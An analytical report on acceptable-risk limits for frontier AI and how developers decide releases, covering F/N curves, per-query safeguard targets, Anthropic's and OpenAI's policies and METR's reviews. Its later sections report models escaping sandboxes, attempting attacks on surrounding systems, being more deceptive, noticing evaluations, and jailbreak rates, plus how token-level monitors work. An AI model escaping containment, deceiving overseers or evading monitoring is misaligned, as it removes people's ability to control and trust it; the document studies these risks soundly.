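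The evidence for the bands is mostly about what people already tolerate. British regulators looked at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, and the NRC compared nuclear power with coal. Koessler and colleagues find that most other regulators seem to have copied existing limits, and that many use the same one-in-a-million figure for individual deaths. Because of this apparent copying, the agreement between regulators is weaker evidence than it looks.

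### Stricter limits for larger death tolls

The limits for a plant's neighbours apply to individual risk, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines as one person's annual probability of death. Societal risk is the probability of a single event that kills many people. A plant that kills one neighbour every year and a plant that kills 1,000 at once every 1,000 years cause the same number of deaths on average, but many regulators set a separate limit for events that kill many people at once.

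They usually draw it as a curve on a chart called an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows how often per year an event may kill at least that many people, *F*. A simple version of the curve is

*F*(*N*) = *C*/*N*ᵃ

where *C* is the frequency allowed for events with at least one death, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. If *a* is 1, an event that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Parts of the US guidelines for dams follow this slope, which keeps the expected number of deaths per year constant. If *a* is 2, the event has to be a hundred times rarer, so the regulator is treating one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total.

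Regulators disagree widely about where the curve should be. For events with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite British rules on transporting dangerous substances, which treat one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set these limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Some of the gap may exist because a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole activity. Even so, the published limits differ too much for a developer to look up what society accepts for 1,000 deaths.

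Extending the British upper limit to the death of all eight billion people, with *a* set to 1, gives a limit of one in 80 billion a year. No regulator designed the curve for extinction, so this figure only indicates what consistency would require.

### Limits proposed for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a looser figure. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to prove before release that the risk of losing control is below a set limit, and suggests that people might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction. He contrasts this with company leaders who put the risk nearer one in ten. The first figure may be a yearly limit and the second a forecast for AI's whole future, in which case they can't be compared directly.

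No developer could show that its model meets Russell's limit. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so they recommend using a risk limit mainly to choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer or regulator first sets a limit on the risk, then maps the steps by which a model could cause the harm. It uses this map to estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and what safeguards would bring the risk back down. Everyday decisions then depend on whether the model has reached that level of ability, which is much easier to test than risk. The NRC similarly uses its safety goals to decide what equipment plants in general must have.

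This method makes thresholds more consistent. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and for biology separately may accept a hundred times more risk in one than in the other without knowing it. The limit also has to match the range of dangers it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch. When they merged these into a single limit, they set it at 100 in a million, about the sum of the three earlier limits.

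Campos and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, want developers to turn the limit into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures danger, for example a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level, or development stops. A developer could choose the hacking tasks by asking experts which ones a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company rose by ten percentage points.

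Their illustrative limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, this would allow a 65% chance of at least one such incident. They think regulators should set the real limit through a democratic process.

The most detailed attempt at a figure is for hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. It then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI to get the harm AI adds. For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year. The developer would have to restrict access until the harm fell to about 1.5% of that amount to stay under a reference limit of $1 billion.

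Anterola and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain these figures are. They chose most of the inputs themselves and scaled the model to fit an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 1.5% figure would be 7.4% at the low end of that interval and 0.74% at the high end. They also count no benefit from defenders using AI, though they think such defences are strongest against phishing, email fraud and common malware, which account for about $50 billion of the harm. Removing all of that would still leave $18 billion, so public access would still exceed the limit. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

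The $1 billion limit is also very strict. It is 0.2% of their estimate of existing cybercrime, and it doesn't account for the model's benefits. Their other proposal, which needs no dollar figures, would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network at least some of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

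*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside body build AI forecasters that can read a developer's code and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster over the next one to twelve months, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. The developer would therefore not make the estimate itself. But there are no past disasters of this kind to check the forecasts against, and forecasters built on leading models may share the blind spots of the models they assess.

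### From a yearly limit to a failure rate per query

Suppose a regulator adopts the British upper limit for dangerous transport, so that misuse of AI may cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths no more than once in 10,000 years. A developer needs four more assumptions to turn this into a target for its safeguards:

- Ten developers share the limit equally, so each may cause a risk of one in 100,000 a year.
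- Each developer receives a trillion queries a year.
- One query in ten million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon that could kill 1,000 people. That makes 100,000 attempts a year.
- One dangerous answer in a million leads to such an attack that would not have happened otherwise.

Without any safeguards, the expected number of attacks per developer would be 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1 a year. The share of dangerous requests that the safeguards may miss is therefore

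0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. This allows ten dangerous answers a year, or one per 100 billion queries of all kinds. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Permitted misses among dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developers sharing the limit | 10 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of queries that are dangerous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
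| Dangerous answers that lead to an attack | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion (Swiss) | 1 in a billion |

A limit of one failure in 10,000 dangerous requests is demanding but testable. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 independent dangerous requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model is within the limit. Current models are far from this. Gray Swan's 2.9% success rate on biological weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra is 290 times the permitted rate, although skilled testers probably succeed more often than typical attackers.

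The least certain assumption is how often a dangerous answer leads to an attack. Nobody has data on this, and if the estimate is off by a factor of 100, so is the target. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If a universal jailbreak spread to every attacker, all 100,000 requests would succeed and the chance of an attack that year would be about one in ten. The developer would have to keep the chance of such a jailbreak spreading to about one in 10,000 a year. No developer could honestly claim to do that today, given AISI's record of getting past every system's safeguards.

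### What laws and codes require

Neither the EU nor California has set a maximum acceptable probability of severe failure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits them to setting risk acceptance criteria and using them to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using a model. The criteria must be measurable, but each developer chooses its own.

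The code also requires a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the margin should allow for abilities that testers failed to bring out, improvements after the tests, and people bypassing the safeguards. It finds that developers often leave this margin out.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) is more specific about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess these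 risks, and follow it.

"Material" sets no numerical threshold, so two companies could estimate the same probability and disagree about whether the law covers it. The penalty is also modest. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with California's law, uses nearly the same definition, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it considers both the scale and the probability of harm. But the framework doesn't state what probability is acceptable. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm about 100 times higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of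 billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't state an acceptable probability either.

### What developers have stated

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest scores for stating a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI. None of the twelve defined its risk tolerance by combining a severity with a probability. xAI set a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but it didn't state how likely such an event could be before the company would act.

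None of the frameworks set a measurable standard for safeguards either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A company that adopted the best practices found in the group would score 54% overall, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge the risk of AI-assisted hacking but set no threshold for it.

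Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI and based their criteria on SaferAI's own proposal, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores measure what companies have written down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability is more solid than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

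### The dispute over marginal risk

Many developers avoid setting a limit on total risk by measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with a stated baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure, because a developer shouldn't be held responsible for crimes that would have happened anyway. They add that the increase should be stated as an absolute number, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

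The dispute is mostly about the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or their competitors' models. If the baseline is the newest model on the market, the accepted risk rises with every release. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, and everyone considers a 5% increase acceptable, the risk is 165% higher after 20 releases, though no company exceeded its limit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that each company could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* similarly argues that talk of an arms race has replaced proper safety goals in government.

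A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help to that of the tools available in 2021. California's law excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from sources other than AI models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot also gives it. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic each year, as freely downloadable models come to give the same help. The best solution is probably to report both the marginal risk, which shows what one company can change by holding back, and the total increase in risk since a fixed date, which shows whether the industry as a whole has gone too far.

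### Whether a number does more harm than good

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether a system meets them. Aviation's limit came from accident statistics, but AI has no record of severe failures. A figure such as one in a million may look scientific when it is mostly a guess. Developers also cannot list every way a general-purpose model might cause harm, let alone assign a probability to each.

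A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and requiring them to count the chance that their safety case is wrong strengthens that incentive. With the earlier figures of 95% confidence in the safety case and a 1% risk if it is wrong, an honest developer can't report a risk below one in 2,000. A developer that ignores its own possible mistakes can report one in a billion. Only the second developer would meet a limit of one in a million. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each judge one step of a scenario without seeing the rest. These measures would make cheating harder but wouldn't supply the missing data.

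Campos and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated limit on risk still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it is. If a company's leaders privately think a release has a one in 1,000 chance of a severe failure and go ahead, they have accepted that risk for everyone else. Stating the limit beforehand lets other people object to it and makes it obvious if the company later relaxes it.

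This is a good argument for stating a limit, but not for trusting every estimate that falls below it. An estimate above the limit should stop a release, because the developer's own analysis shows too much risk. But an estimate below it should count as only one piece of evidence, alongside tests of the model's abilities and the record of smaller failures.

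## How AI developers decide whether to deploy

AI developers have to decide whether to release each model, even if they have never stated what probability of disaster they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make this decision under policies they wrote themselves, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such a policy by March 2025. The steps are similar across companies. Staff test what the model can do and compare the results with the policy's capability thresholds. If the model has reached a threshold, they add safeguards and judge the remaining risk, and then senior people approve or refuse the release.

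### The three policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical must meet the same condition during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

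Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic recommends an argument that any developer whose model reaches the threshold should be able to make.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
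| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same, for well-funded teams as well |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out serious sabotage, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | The model won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace large teams of top researchers, or speed them up dramatically | Neither state-backed users nor the company's own staff can cause a catastrophe with it, and it is unlikely to cause one itself |

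Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations itself. It separately describes the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. For known weapons, it plans to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with bug bounties and vetting for users who get exemptions. It expects this to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, but says it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

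Anthropic explains its overall judgement in a Risk Report every three to six months, so most releases happen between reports. It publishes a separate analysis for a new model only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

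Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the safety case before releasing the model externally. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

After a release, developers rely entirely on monitoring and response to catch failures. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for newly found jailbreaks. Anthropic must later report any important safeguard that it changed or failed to apply, which is how one of the failures described below became public.

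### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For a coding agent, the scope would specify the model, its permissions and its users. An objective might be that the agent destroys a customer's data in fewer than one in a million tasks. The arguments would explain why the permission system and the monitor together achieve this, and the evidence would include test results for each and for the two combined. If the developer later gave the agent access to payment accounts, the old case would no longer apply.

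AI developers are vaguest about the objective. Anthropic's recommended arguments resemble safety cases, but it is unclear whether doubling a tiny risk would count as "significantly more likely". Anthropic used to list the specific controls that each level of ability required. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" and asks for a strong argument instead. This allows for new kinds of safeguard, but an outsider can check a list. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and thinks that outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

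OpenAI wants to apply safety cases earlier, to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

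Making the decision earlier makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which happened before any release decision. The third heading is also welcome, because a case that ignored earlier incidents would omit some of the best evidence about its own errors. Still, if a company calls its guideline an aspiration, outsiders have little basis for holding the company to it when a run goes ahead with a weak case.

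The evidence that a model is safe may become less trustworthy as models improve. For misalignment, Anthropic's policy at first accepts a fairly simple safety case, based mostly on what a model can't do. Later cases will have to rely on restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive. By the time AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the analysis in the safety case, so Anthropic recommends considering whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

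### What "low" means

Under these policies, developers state their final judgments about risk in words. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rates risks as "very low" or "low" in its Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't require a probability or specify what probability "low" stands for.

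Readers could reasonably take "low" to mean one in 100 or one in 100,000. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion at the first probability and $100 million at the second. A release with a $10 billion benefit would therefore fail the expected value test at one in 100 but pass at one in 100,000. A numerical estimate would probably be a guess, for the reasons given in the section on estimating failure rates, but readers would at least know what they were disagreeing with.

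Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. The 186-page report formally breaks risks down into parts, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons, though neither went above "low". According to the post, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best tests had saturated. Once a model gets nearly full marks, a test can't measure how much further the model's abilities extend.

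The weapons rating changed because the February rating had wrongly assumed that the safeguards applied to everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's contractors used its models without the biological weapons filters for eleven months, in 133 million exchanges. If one exchange in ten million were a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, as the earlier calculation assumed, there would have been about 13. The real number is probably lower, because a company knows more about its contractors than about anonymous users, and the models' own refusals may have stopped some attempts. Ord and colleagues' allowance for a flawed argument is meant for errors like this false assumption, which more jailbreak tests would not have found.

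Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, credits the company with revealing alarming facts it did not have to reveal. A company that published less would look safer, so comparing companies by the number of problems they report can mislead.

Near the end of the decision, a Risk Report has to explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The policy gives no method for comparing them and sets no level of risk at which a release must stop. It also lets Anthropic go ahead when AI across the whole industry poses a high risk, partly on the grounds that its own contribution is relatively small. Anthropic would then have to compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Trust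 would both have to approve. These are demanding conditions for a company to set itself, but they still allow a release that a limit on total risk would forbid.

### METR's review and the factor of two

Outsiders have checked Anthropic's risk rating for automated research more closely than its other ratings. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than people can prepare for them. In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk as low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized Anthropic's argument for relying partly on a survey, because METR's own research shows how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The review also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

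The second criticism mattered within months. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

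Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

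METR is right, because a speed-up of 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2 when the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later estimate as a doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic could fairly say that its best estimate was below the threshold and probably too high. But readers of the public report would have concluded that the threshold was some way off, when the private report showed that Anthropic might already have crossed it.

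In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the two organisations disagreed about how close Anthropic had been to a level that calls for much stronger precautions.

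METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Anthropic had given METR internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and had let it interview staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence could have caused the speed-up that worries people. But the public now has to trust METR's reading of material that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

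After reading the public version, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also estimated how much more productive researchers must be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing as well as better methods, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for their experiments, so if labour and computing matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, but its closeness to her estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR had warned that this kind of self-report is poorly calibrated.

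Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. As a result, if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must now give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The faster pace also weakens the timetable, because at double speed a report every six months covers as much progress as a yearly report used to.

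### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's largest safety decision of 2026 was about training. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

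OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, so some runs with tools were not monitored. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any policy that assigns safeguards by capability has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model will also give it safeguards that are too weak.

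The new system begins with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the run unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule is better than the practice on 27 June, when staff investigated a correct alert and let the run continue, because staff must now justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. It will only help if staff keep following it after many false alarms.

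OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that an agent could not reach the internet by breaking into just one service. The July agents had needed to compromise only the shared service for installing software, so the redesign removes a single point of failure.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That 20% applies only to monitored work, so Constantin's description, "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", overstates the share unless all the work is monitored. If half of OpenAI's computing were monitored, the overall figure would be about 10%. Suppose the monitored work costs $10 billion a year. Monitoring would then cost $2 billion, which would be worth spending if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss by more than one in 5,000. The cost may fall, as Anthropic's did when it redesigned its filters. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would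 not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals. The company used the time to rebuild its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and it came after an attack that another company had detected.

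### Astra and the Critical threshold

While the pause was under way, OpenAI was testing a new model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It immediately extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain threshold, because a false alarm wastes some computing, while missing a real crossing could leave a dangerous model without the protection it needs.

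On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at the Critical level. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. It also gained full administrator rights on a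 hardened operating system.

There is less evidence about safeguards. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and account checks, but 8.5% is a high failure rate for a layer that protects against the most dangerous uses of such a model. On tests that tempted models to attack the systems around them, Sol tried in 56% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But by the rule of three, even a hundred tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

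OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, but did not estimate the remaining risk. It limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, initially to a small group of testers, and warned ordinary users that the new monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. The access limits probably reduce the danger from misuse more than the improvement in refusals does, because even a perfect jailbreak doesn't work for someone without access.

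### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

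OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 is better evidence that its process works than any number of approvals, since a process that never blocks a release might not involve any real checks. OpenAI reportedly stopped the model because of how it behaved, whereas the thresholds in its framework concern what a model can do. A policy based only on capabilities and filters could have allowed the release.

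In the same month as the GPT-6.2 release, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to Help Net Security. In tests, the model left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had, but it more often said it suspected it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A developer should therefore lower its estimate of the risk by less than the sandbox results alone would suggest.

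Anthropic had also rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as "low". Mythos 5.2 could be ten times safer than its predecessor, or no safer, and still receive the same rating. Outsiders also cannot tell how much worse a model would have to be before Anthropic rated its risk above low, or whether Anthropic would then hold the model back.

### Thresholds discovered late

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, but OpenAI could not know that Astra was Critical until it had trained and tested the model. On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI first recognised that Astra might be Critical, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they had not moved to the stricter environment. Some of Astra's development therefore almost certainly took place under weaker protection than the framework requires for a model of its ability.

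OpenAI can reasonably answer that, in this case, it acted within hours of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level, that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented that attack. But a developer who waits for test results will always apply the strictest safeguards late. A better rule would apply them to any training run that could plausibly produce a Critical model. OpenAI's requirement to monitor every training run with tools for models at least as capable as Sol is a step towards that rule.

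OpenAI is also revising the framework just as a model has reached its highest level. Constantin reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that the company thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. The changes announced so far add precautions during training, so there is little sign that OpenAI is loosening the rules to suit Astra. The main open question is whether the new version will keep the promise about development.

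### Clauses about rivals

Both companies' policies let competitors' behaviour affect their own safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

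Those conditions address part of the worry, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause, like the argument that a rival will release anyway, makes much more sense for misuse than for misalignment.

Anthropic's change went further. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

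Anthropic still commits to delaying a model past the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument, in which case Anthropic has to match them. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is more likely than either of these situations, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

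Anthropic's argument is reasonable. A promise to stop regardless of what others do can harm the company and achieve nothing, and a company that expects to break such a promise shouldn't make it. The objection is also reasonable. A commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, and that is when the new policy is weakest. OpenAI's pause weakens Anthropic's case a little, because it shows that a company can stop for a while and stay among the leaders.

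OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that all developers agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. The proposal would remove the competitive reason for weakening safeguards, but only if the companies agreed on the details and somebody could verify compliance.

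### Weaker protection inside the company

The policies grew out of decisions about releasing models, and models used inside a company have often had weaker safeguards. This makes some sense for misuse, because a company knows its staff and can supervise them. But for misalignment, internal use needs the stronger safeguards. Anthropic notes in its policy that the risk of sabotage is currently greatest inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety.

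Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this test. The August report disclosed an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. For models past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but it does not commit to adopting them.

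OpenAI has closed much of the gap since July. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which cites OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in an outside pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

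### The developer as its own judge

The company that will profit from a release decides at every step whether it is safe enough. OpenAI's advisory group is part of OpenAI, and the company's leadership can overrule it. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision with a company officer. The people involved may be sincere and still tend to accept a favourable argument too quickly. The difference between the private and public August reports shows how a small choice of words can favour the company.

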